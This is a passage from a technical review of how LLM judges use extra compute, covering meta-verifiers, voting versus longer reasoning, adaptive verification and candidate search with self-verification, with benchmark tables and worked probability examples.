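The paper gives no values for k, m and t, but hypothetical values show why the check matters. Suppose the judge writes 16 analyses, each with a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong proof and a 20% chance of inventing one in a correct proof. In both cases, the probability of at least one objection is 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%, so a rule that rejects a proof after any objection is useless. Suppose the meta-verifier then checks each objection five times and is right 90% of the time. A majority of the five checks confirms a real flaw 99% of the time and an invented one 0.9% of the time. If one confirmed objection is enough to reject a proof, the procedure still rejects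 97% of wrong proofs but only 2.7% of correct ones.

This calculation assumes that the five checks err independently. If the meta-verifier instead accepts the same tenth of invented faults on every check, its error rate on invented faults is still 10%, but the procedure rejects 28% of correct proofs, and adding more checks does not lower the 28%.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, though they give no rate of agreement.

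They used the judge's marks to train a proof generator, which also learned to assess its own work. An earlier generator, asked to write and judge a proof in the same run, tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. In the new scheme, the proof's mark made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it worthless, with accurate reasons, receives a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof perfect receives zero.

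For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. In every later round, the system took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model wrote one revised proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or as soon as one proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

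Mathematicians graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90. For the problems it solved completely, its proofs passed all 64 checks. For the others, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

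These results support the system as a whole but do not isolate the effect of meta-verification. The search ranks proofs by plain averages and accepts them only when the verdicts are unanimous, so the meta-verifier contributed through training, not during the search. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved as many of the 2025 IMO problems as this system did, using general-purpose models and only an optional review of the critiques.

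Such a review is particularly useful if the checking method itself creates false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a model rewrites a proof as a series of small blocks and checks each one. Rewriting can introduce errors that were not in the original proof, so a final stage checks each reported error against the original to decide whether it is genuine.

### Writing one verdict from many critiques

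A meta-judge can also read all the critiques together and write its own verdict. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Following a single prompt, the judge explains the topic as if to a beginner, looks for gaps in the explanation, and then decides. It does this ten times at temperature 0.4. It then receives the question again with all ten results, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each, and gives a final verdict.

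| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One verdict, ordinary prompt | 64.6% |
| One verdict, teaching prompt | 74.0% |
| Majority of ten, teaching prompt | 77.7% |
| Final verdict after reading all ten | 78.6% |

The prompt accounts for most of the gain. Reading the critiques adds 0.9 points to the majority vote. That is three pairs out of 350 in a single run, so it could easily be chance.

Morandi also reports that the final verdict differed from the majority on 24 pairs and was right on 18 of them. These figures are inconsistent. Each pair has only two possible verdicts, so the majority must have been right on the other six, and the net gain should be 12 pairs, or 3.4 points. Unreadable final verdicts, which counted as wrong, affected about five pairs and could explain only part of the gap.

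Synthesis is easier to justify when the outputs can't be counted as votes. A majority vote needs verdicts that can match, such as A or B, while a model can compare ten pieces of written feedback that all differ. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a preference-judging method that merges the criteria from several runs into one broader assessment. A single run often focuses on one prominent quality of an answer and overlooks others, so the runs complement each other even if they reach the same verdict.

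*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes systems that only count independent scores from systems in which a later step uses earlier findings, for example by having several verifiers each test one claim. But a model can use a critique without checking it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge reads arguments from a model that proposes an answer and, in some conditions, from a critic. The judge gpt-oss worked through the problem itself when it saw no consensus between the two. When it had opening statements from both, it tended to rely on them instead, even when its verdict was correct. Qwen3.5 nearly always did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

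### When a critique is easier to check than an answer

One objection to using a meta-judge to check a judge's critiques is that the meta-judge would need checking too, and so on without end. This would be decisive if each level were as hard as the one below. Shao and colleagues reply that testing an alleged fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples.

This is plausible for specific complaints. A meta-judge can test the claim that Carol's solution mixes minutes and hours by looking at a single line. But to confirm a critique that reports no errors, it would have to go through the entire solution again. That explains why Shao and colleagues ask their meta-verifier to test only complaints. It also limits how much meta-judging can help best-of-N, where the harmful mistakes are usually wrong candidates that the judge has accepted.

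A complaint is also easier to check when there is something to test it against. In the debate experiments, an invented rule for a visual puzzle was hard to defend because it had to fit several worked examples. A false account of what a program does was much easier to make plausible to a judge that did not run it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about the quality of critiques when given a description of a known bug.

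In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 32 graduates, using multiple-choice questions in five subjects. One group answered directly. A second saw two people's answers, wrote a critique and then gave their own answer. A third saw two answers and two critiques. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% in the first group to 82.5% in the second and 90.6% in the third.

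People at the higher levels had more material, so it is fairer to compare them with a vote that took the same total effort. A vote among critiques was 86.6% accurate in mathematics, four points below the people who assessed critiques. In the other four subjects the difference was between 0 and 2.6 points. With 64 questions per subject, a four-point difference corresponds to fewer than three questions.

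The advantage did not continue when people assessed the work of AI models on harder questions. With critiques from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, people's accuracy in mathematics was 68.8% when they judged answers, 70.3% when they judged critiques and 65.6% when they judged critiques of critiques. Accuracy also fell at that last level in both mathematics and English when the critiques came from a smaller model. The falls were small, but they do not support adding levels indefinitely. Wen and colleagues conclude that the AI models were notably weak at critiquing critiques.

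In practice, the regress stops at some outside source of truth. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the judge's complaints with an expert's annotations of the proof and is told not to grade the proof itself. It can therefore be used to test and train judges, but not on new proofs, which have no annotations. Shao and colleagues based their meta-verifier on expert ratings and then applied it to proofs that no expert had seen. Liu and colleagues used known best answers in the same way. Both systems therefore depend on how well what they learned from labelled examples generalizes to new ones.

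They are least likely to carry over where the judge and the meta-judge make the same mistakes. Even different models often do, and these pairs are more alike than most. Liu and colleagues built their judge and meta-judge on the same Gemma model, and Shao and colleagues trained a single model to do both jobs. Morandi found cases in which all ten verdicts contained the same mistake, which leaves a meta-judge no correct critique to choose.

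A meta-judge with the same blind spot as the judge may throw out the few correct critiques. Suppose that the judge is right about a wrong proof in only 10% of its runs, because the flawed step looks convincing. If the meta-judge tends to accept the step too, it might keep 50% of the critiques that object to it and 80% of those that do not. The share of right verdicts among those kept then falls from 10% to 6.5%. Over all candidates, the same meta-judge could still keep right verdicts twice as often as wrong ones and appear to be a good filter. A test of a meta-judge should therefore measure how often it keeps right verdicts, and how often it keeps wrong ones, on just the candidates where most of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

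## Longer reasoning per verdict or more verdicts

If a judge almost always overlooks an error, neither more votes nor a meta-judge helps much. The compute for extra runs could instead go into one longer run. In a longer critique, the judge can recompute a result, try a small case or return to a step that it passed the first time. This extra reasoning can change a candidate's acceptance propensity, which repeated runs leave unchanged.

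Suppose a short run finds the error in a wrong candidate 10% of the time, and a run nine times as long finds it 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine short runs rejects the candidate less than once in 1,000 cases. If one reported error is enough to reject, nine short runs reject it 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹), about as often as the long run. But if short runs also report a nonexistent error in correct candidates 10% of the time, the same rule rejects 61% of correct candidates too. And if finding the error takes a calculation that doesn't fit into a short run, no number of short runs will find it.

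One long run and several short ones can use different amounts of computation even if they generate the same number of tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) notes that tokens late in a long run take more computation, because the model processes everything before each token it writes. Separate runs can also proceed at the same time, which shortens the wait. But every run reads the candidate again. Nine runs on a coding session of 49,000 tokens, the average length in the study by Peng and colleagues, read 441,000 tokens before they write anything, although a provider can reduce this computation by storing the shared input.

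### Training a judge to check for longer

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, to judge solutions to competition problems. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They collected 16 solutions per training problem and dropped every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because such problems teach a judge to guess from the problem's difficulty instead of looking for the mistake.

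Shi and Jin tested the judge on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. During training, its accuracy on solutions to the 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% as its critiques grew longer. A majority vote over up to 64 verdicts raised this to 97.5%. On the 2025 problems, voting reached 96.0%. The 2025 problems are the fairer test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to decide which version of the judge to keep. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to do the same job, scored 80.9% on the 2024 problems and 75.3% on the 2025 problems.

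In one of their examples, the judge assessed a solution that derived a formula for a sequence starting at 25/11. The judge used the extra length to follow the derivation step by step and then work out an early term to see whether the formula held.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, though. Accuracy rose quickly early in training, while length only fluctuated, and length grew steadily later, when accuracy was levelling off. Training changed how the judge checked as well as how much it wrote, so the result doesn't isolate the value of longer reasoning.

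Shi and Jin attribute the errors that remain after 64 votes to biases in the model that more compute cannot remove. Problem difficulty does not fully explain these errors. The judge misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to a problem that the generator solved 67% of the time. Four of the 2025 problems each had only one correct candidate among 256, and the judge's scores identified it for only one of the four. The other three needed spatial reasoning, at which the underlying model is weak.

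### Heimdall's rule for choosing an answer

To choose among candidates, Shi and Jin group them by final answer. Let N_a be the number of candidates that reach answer a, and let r_a be the share of yes verdicts over all of them. The system submits the answer with the highest value of

r_a − α · ln(Nk) / (N_a k + 1),

where α is a setting, 0.1 in their tests. The subtracted term is a penalty for uncertainty, and it shrinks as verdicts on that answer accumulate. They call the rule pessimistic verification, a name that Huang and colleagues later used for their different rule of rejecting a proof after any objection.

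Suppose there are eight candidates with four verdicts each. One candidate gives answer A, and all four of its verdicts are yes. Six candidates give answer B, and 23 of their 24 verdicts are yes. A scores 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 and B scores 0.958 − 0.014 = 0.944, so the system submits B. A has the larger penalty because it has only four verdicts. If the shares of yes verdicts stay the same with 64 verdicts per candidate, A scores 0.990 and B scores 0.957, so the system submits A. With a very large α, the rule becomes self-consistency, since the most common answer has the smallest penalty.

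On the 2025 AIME, the generator, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, solved 54.2% of the problems with one attempt and 70% with self-consistency. With 256 candidates per problem and 64 verdicts on each candidate, the rule solved 83.3%, while 93.3% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. The rule solved 25 problems, compared with 21 for self-consistency, and used 16,384 verdicts per problem.

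The rule also did better than scoring each candidate separately by its average verdict. The advantage was clearest when each candidate had few verdicts, so that one lucky acceptance could decide the outcome, and when there were very many candidates. Shi and Jin attribute the advantage with many candidates to grouping solutions that reach the same answer, because averaging over a group makes the score depend less on how any one solution is written. Written proofs can seldom be grouped this way.

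### Reasoning and voting in a pairwise judge

The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reads two answers, reasons about them and names the better one. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 otherwise. They also trained a direct judge, which names the better answer without reasoning, on the same data and base models. The table gives the accuracy of both on parts of RewardBench.

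| Part of RewardBench | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, 16 votes | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning | 32B, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

On mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning part, reasoning added 10.5 points for the smaller judge and 7.4 for the larger one, and 16 votes added another 3.8 and 0.3. Reasoning sometimes lowered scores on other parts, such as safety, where the smaller judge lost 4.8 points and voting recovered only 0.6.

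The researchers also limited how many tokens the judge could spend on reasoning, and accuracy rose with the limit at all three model sizes they tried. Unlike the Heimdall experiment, this varies reasoning length within one trained judge. But a judge that reaches the limit has to cut its reasoning short and answer, so part of the loss under a tight limit may come from the interruption, and a judge trained to be brief might lose less. The study reports these results separately from the voting results and does not match the two for compute.

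Extra runs can also go to new comparisons instead of repeated ones. With eight candidates for each MATH problem, a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons. Repeating each comparison eight times used 56 runs and raised the larger judge's success rate from 90.0% to 90.4%. Comparing every pair once used 28 runs and reached 90.3%.

### Comparisons at similar cost

*Hard2Verify* tests whether many short runs can replace a long one. It scores judges on single steps of competition proofs, using the same harmonic mean as Huang and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller model hardly improved on one such run.

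The researchers suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments. They did not give the two methods equal numbers of tokens, and they combined the runs only by majority vote, which cannot help a judge that accepts nearly every step, as the weaker judges in this benchmark do. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, claim that with their stricter rule, repeated checks improve a judge more efficiently than longer reasoning does.

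*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared two ways for a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution, using about the same number of runs for each. The judge either wrote eight critiques of the whole solution and took a vote, or wrote one critique for each step with the earlier steps in view. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with human labels and an average of 7.56 steps. The scores combine accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

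| Judge | One critique | Vote of eight | One critique per step | Vote of eight on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

One critique per step beat the vote for all four judges, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The advantage came from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the vote was better for two judges, in one case by 6.3 points. The critiques may have differed in length, so the same number of runs may not use the same number of tokens. The last column is not part of the matched comparison, because its method takes about 60 runs per solution.

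When the judge checked each step instead of judging the solution as a whole, it accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones. To choose among candidates, averaging the step scores worked better than taking the lowest, which could let one mistakenly low score rule out a correct solution. Including a verdict on the whole solution in the average improved the results further.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compared extending one critique with sampling several separate critiques under the same token budget. Its judge, ThinkPRM, is a small reasoning model fine-tuned on 1,000 critiques whose step labels matched human labels. The parallel method averaged the scores from two or four separate critiques, while the sequential method had the judge continue a single critique after the phrase "Let's verify again". The two methods selected candidates about equally well,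 though separate critiques did slightly better in some cases.

However, asking for another check is a weak form of longer reasoning because the judge continues from a verdict it has already given, and the researchers observed that it can commit to a judgment too early. Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy without suitable training. On 200 olympiad-level solutions, a judge without such training became less accurate once its reasoning went past 16,000 tokens.

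When models solve problems, whether longer reasoning beats parallel attempts also seems to depend on how the model is made to reason longer. *L1* (2025) used models trained by reinforcement learning to reason to a chosen length, and found that voting over parallel attempts was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* prompted models to revise their answers up to 40 times, and found that independent attempts raised coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) much more for the same number of tokens. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for competitive programming scored about 0.49 with successive rounds of checking and revision and about 0.45 with parallel attempts, both at 160,000 tokens. Combining the two worked best. These results are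 only indirect evidence about judges, because a solver's mistakes are spread over many different answers, whereas wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same question are all identical.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts both input and output tokens. Its system splits a solution into pieces, looks for errors in each and puts every alleged error to a vote. The researchers varied how finely the system split solutions and, separately, the number of votes per alleged error, from 1 to 30. After training, the system rejected a larger share of wrong solutions for the same number of tokens, and it reached 58% with just over a quarter of the compute. But finer splitting adds narrower runs instead of making one run longer. An equal-token comparison of one long run with several short ones still seems to be missing for current reasoning judges.

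### Long runs only when short runs disagree

A system can also use short runs to decide which candidates need a long one. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, built a judge called FlexiVe on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. The judge makes k short runs that skip the thinking phase. Each names the first wrong step or reports no error.
2. The system divides the count of the most common result by k. If this agreement is at least a threshold τ, that result is final.
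3. Otherwise the judge makes k/8 long runs, or one if k is below 8, and these decide.

A long run uses 27 to 40 times as many tokens as a short one. At 30 times as many, the short runs use 27% as many tokens as the long runs they may replace (for k of 8 or more). If 30% of candidates go on to long runs, the procedure uses 57% as many tokens as giving every candidate the long runs. It stops saving tokens once about 73% of candidates go on.

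Untrained short runs are unreliable. On two sets of problems, only 39% to 56% of the errors they reported were right. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the short mode by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right step and a penalty for unsuitable length. The training used only 1,526 examples, and it improved the long mode too. These are the scores on ProcessBench:

| FlexiVe setting | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
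|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 short runs, 4 long if needed | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| 128 short runs, 16 long if needed | 83.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| 64 long runs for every solution | 88.1 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Using four times as many runs added 1.1 points, and always reasoning at length added another 5.5. In the 128-run setting, every disputed solution already gets 16 long runs, and further votes usually add little. Much of the 5.5-point gap therefore probably comes from solutions on which the short runs agreed on a wrong result.

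The reported savings combine the effects of several causes. With eight short runs, FlexiVe scored higher on MATH than its base model did as a judge and used about a third of the tokens, but the base model had not had FlexiVe's training. In the conference version of the paper, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GenPRM-32B, a judge with 32 billion parameters, needs about 2.3 times as much computation as FlexiVe. A model of that size also needs about 2.3 times as much computation per token as one with 14 billion parameters, so if the final FlexiVe still has 14 billion, the difference in size could account for the whole saving.

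Zhong and colleagues also built their judge, FlexiVe, into a system for solving problems. The system interrupts the generator at words such as "hmm" and prompts it to state whether its solution is complete. If it is, the solution goes to FlexiVe. If FlexiVe finds an error, the generator writes one new solution, which the system accepts without another check. With eight short runs of FlexiVe, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, and the system used 4% fewer tokens than the generator alone. Without FlexiVe, it used 33% fewer, so the judge used up most of the tokens saved by stopping the generator early.

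The method's weakness is that it treats agreement as a sign of correctness. With eight short runs and a threshold of 0.75, six matching results decide the verdict. If a short run passes a particular wrong solution 60% of the time, the system accepts that solution without a long run in 32% of cases. If a short run passes it 95% of the time, this rises to 99%, even if a long run would always find the error. Long runs are therefore used on candidates where the short runs disagree, and they miss the errors that short runs consistently overlook, where longer reasoning would help most.

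Requiring all eight short runs to agree would send that second solution to a long run 34% of the time. Correct solutions that short runs pass 95% of the time would go to a long run just as often, so the method would save less computation. Zhong and colleagues set k and τ by experiment and leave a systematic test of both to future work.

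## Searching many candidates with repeated self-verification

Even if a judge rejects a correct solution in nearly every run, the system can still succeed if another candidate reaches the same answer by an argument the judge accepts. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) therefore increased both the number of candidates and the number of verdicts on each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote and judged the solutions, a practice known as self-verification. It had no tools and no special training as a judge.

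The search has four steps:

1. The model writes 200 candidates at temperature 1.5.
2. It judges each candidate up to 50 times at temperature 1, and the candidate's score is its share of yes verdicts.
3. All candidates within 0.05 of the highest score go on a shortlist. If only one is on it, the system submits that one.
4. Otherwise the model compares every pair on the shortlist 100 times, and the system submits the candidate that wins the most pairings.

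The paper also gives a slightly different rule for step 4, in which comparisons begin only if the three best candidates score within 5% of one another and disagree on the final answer.

On the AIME, the search collected 50 verdicts on each of 200 candidates, or 10,000 verdicts per problem. On the other tests, the system saved compute by starting with ten verdicts per candidate. It dropped candidates that scored below 0.2, kept at most 15 for each final answer, and collected all 50 verdicts only on those that remained.

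| Method | AIME | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 of 15 | 426 of 500 | 104 of 200 | 63 of 140 |
| Self-consistency, 200 candidates | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-consistency, 1,000 candidates | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Search, 200 candidates | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one candidate | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each result comes from a single run on a model from September 2024. The AIME test has only 15 problems, and the lead over self-consistency on MATH is seven problems out of 500. The lead of 22 problems out of 140 on LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, is harder to attribute to chance. On AIME, 11 of the 15 problems had at least one correct candidate, but the search selected a correct answer for only eight.

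The comparison with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, depends on whose scores one uses. The table gives the published scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 26% on the AIME instead of 44%, but 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%. The higher LiveBench score would put it ahead of the search, which scored 69%.

### One correct solution among 200

Problem 11 of the AIME exam asks how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfy a + b + c = 300 and

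a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

The two conditions imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so one of the numbers is 100 and the other two add up to 200. There are 201 ways to split 200 between two numbers, and three choices for which number is 100. This counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times, so the answer is 3 × 201 − 2 = 601.

Only one of the 200 candidates reached 601. The most common answer was 1, which comes from finding only the triple (100, 100, 100).

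| Final answer | Number of candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |
| Nine other answers | 19 | 0.22 or less |

The scores are probably the highest in each group, since Zhao and colleagues describe 0.36 as a limit on every candidate that answered 1.

Repeated verdicts helped pick out the one correct candidate for this problem. Out of 50 verdicts each, it got 49 yes verdicts and the next-highest candidate got 38. If every candidate had the score listed for its answer, a single verdict on each would accept about 75 wrong candidates, and a random pick among those accepted would be correct little more than 1% of the time. A weighted vote would probably have failed, because the 124 candidates that answered 1 needed an average score of only about 0.008 to outweigh the correct one.

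### Why a larger pool can be easier to search

More candidates make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they also give the judge more wrong ones to reject. To isolate the second effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems with at least one correct candidate. With the number of verdicts per candidate fixed, the share of these problems solved rose as the number of candidates grew, although one would expect the extra wrong candidates to lower it. They call this implicit scaling and attribute it to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, which makes it easier to verify.

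A larger pool had more correct candidates, so one of them was more likely to score very high. The judge did not improve, because its verdicts on one candidate do not depend on the others. The smaller pools were random samples from the same 200 candidates and their stored verdicts, with the final comparisons left out.

Those extra chances can help even if all the correct solutions are equally well written. Suppose a judge gives five verdicts per candidate and accepts correct candidates with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.6. With one candidate of each kind, the higher score belongs to the correct one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. With very many of each, the winner will have five yes verdicts, and the share of such candidates that are correct is

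0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 81%.

A larger pool therefore makes the selection stricter, much as a unanimity rule does, without any difference in the writing.

Luck in the verdicts is probably not the main cause, though, because with 50 verdicts the standard deviation of a candidate's score is at most 0.07. The larger pools were also harder in that they had more wrong candidates for each correct one. If 5% of candidates are correct, a pool of five with a correct candidate usually has four wrong ones, while a pool of 200 has about 19 wrong candidates for each correct one. The success rate rose anyway, which suggests that the judge accepts some correct solutions far more consistently than others.

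It is less clear whether good writing is the reason. A solution might also score well because it uses a method familiar to the judge, and Zhao and colleagues report no separate measure of writing quality. They also left out problems that self-consistency already solved and problems whose candidates were almost all correct or almost all wrong, so the trend may not hold for those.

Wrong solutions also vary in how convincing they are, and a larger pool can contain a wrong one that outscores every correct one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found signs of this on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with a trained discriminative verifier. Best-of-N was only slightly worse than self-consistency when N was small, but far worse when N was large. Weighted self-consistency did better than plain self-consistency throughout.

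### Comparing solutions to locate the error

The final comparisons contributed much of the gain on two of the four tests.

| Problems solved | Self-consistency | Search without comparisons | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, collecting up to 50 verdicts per candidate without comparing candidates to each other did slightly worse than using no judge. The top three candidates had an average score of nearly 0.9, so the scores barely separated them.

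Zhao and colleagues argue that comparison helps because models often overlook an error but can recognize it when shown where to look. If two solutions give different answers, at least one contains an error, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for it. The researchers' prompts have the judge go through both solutions line by line, list the disagreements, trace each to its source, make the best case for both sides, and only then choose.

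The test doesn't give the two versions equal compute, since a shortlist of three takes 300 comparisons that the simpler version doesn't make. Using that compute for more verdicts on individual candidates would probably have helped less, because 50 verdicts per candidate already give a fairly precise estimate of how likely the model is to accept it.

A judge can also use the other candidates to score each one without comparing them in pairs. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier to score each candidate based on the whole pool. Its scores better estimated the probability that a candidate was correct, which improved best-of-N selection.

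### Rewriting a solution before judging it

A chain of thought helps solve a problem but is hard to check, so Zhao and colleagues had the judge rewrite each candidate as a theorem, supporting lemmas and proofs. While rewriting, the judge gives the solution the benefit of the doubt. It then checks the new version sentence by sentence and lists suspicious claims. A claim counts as a fatal error only if the final answer depends on it, the judge cannot prove it, and correcting it changes the answer or breaks the argument.

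They tested several prompts on 1,080 candidates for 54 hard MATH problems and 120 candidates for six AIME problems. They collected 20 verdicts per candidate and chose a cut-off that balanced accepting wrong candidates against rejecting correct ones.

| Prompt | MATH, correct rejected | MATH, wrong accepted | AIME, correct rejected | AIME, wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
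| Without rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Parts judged in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Rewriting made only a small difference on MATH. It made a larger difference on the AIME, but that result comes from just six problems. Splitting the check into separate conversations made the judge worse. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, however, one critique per step beat a vote. The judge in that study could still see the earlier steps when it critiqued each one, which may explain why the results differ.

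Rewriting also doesn't suit every problem. One part of LiveBench Math asks for a list of numbers that match formulas to the gaps in a proof, and such a list can't sensibly be written as a theorem. The search did worse than self-consistency only on this part, scoring 22.7% against 25.0%.

### Cost and smaller judges

One verdict on an AIME solution takes about 13,000 tokens of output, so 10,000 verdicts take 130 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this costs about $650 per problem at the prices of the time. The preliminary round of ten verdicts reduces the cost to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge reduces it to $12.

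With Flash judging the larger model's candidates, the search solved seven AIME problems and 84 of the LiveBench Reasoning puzzles, still more than self-consistency. On MATH it solved 456, four fewer than self-consistency. This version costs about as much as self-consistency with 500 candidates, so comparing it with 500 is fairer than with 200. The results change little, though, because self-consistency had already stopped improving. On the AIME, self-consistency did no better with 10,000 candidates than with 50.

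### How well models judged without guidance

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark from difficult cases left over from the search, each with a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. Models either judged one solution at a time or were given both and asked which was correct. The prompts left out the rewriting and the detailed steps. The table gives accuracy for one run and, in the last column, for a majority vote over five runs.

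| Model | Correct solution accepted | Wrong solution rejected | Right choice of two | Right choice, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% | 92.0% |

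Voting made GPT-4o, which was right less than half the time, less accurate. It improved the two reasoning models, which were usually right, by seven to nine points. Condorcet's theorem predicts the direction of both changes. These cases had been hard for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the figures understate how well the models judge ordinary solutions. The large gap between older models and reasoning models suggests that newer judges may need less of the guidance that Gemini 1.5 Pro got.

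### Tournaments instead of every pair

Comparing every pair of 200 candidates would take 19,900 matches, but a knockout tournament needs only 199. If only one of N candidates is correct and it wins each match with probability a, it wins the tournament with probability a^(log₂ N). At a = 0.85, that is 61% with eight candidates and 38% with 64. Repeating each match and taking the majority verdict raises a, as long as the judge's errors vary between runs.

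A Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, eliminates no candidates and repeatedly pairs those with similar results. In *$V_1$*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version in which the judge gives each candidate in a match a mark from 1 to 10. A candidate's score is its share of wins, with each match weighted by the difference in marks divided by 9, so a 9 to 3 win has a weight of 0.67 and a 6 to 5 win has a weight of 0.11. Every candidate first plays a minimum number of matches, and the remaining matches go to pairs with close scores.

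With 16 candidates per problem, comparing candidates in pairs instead of scoring them separately raised the share of CodeContests programming problems that gpt-oss-20B solved from 66.1% to 73.3%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the candidates chosen by the tournament solved 76.3% with 48 comparisons, against 72.5% when the pairs were random. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote eight possible repairs for each of 300 real software issues, and the chosen repair worked in 33.3% of cases with comparisons and 28.3% with separate scores.

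Singh and colleagues also compared the methods using the same number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem, a small Qwen model solved about 45% of programming problems with comparisons and 33% with separate marks. But the version with separate marks seems to have used its calls on 32 candidates with one mark each, so the result doesn't show how comparisons would perform against repeated marks on the same candidates.

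Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, provide such a test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system compares each of 20 programs with four randomly chosen others, and gives each program i a strength s_i that best fits the results under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

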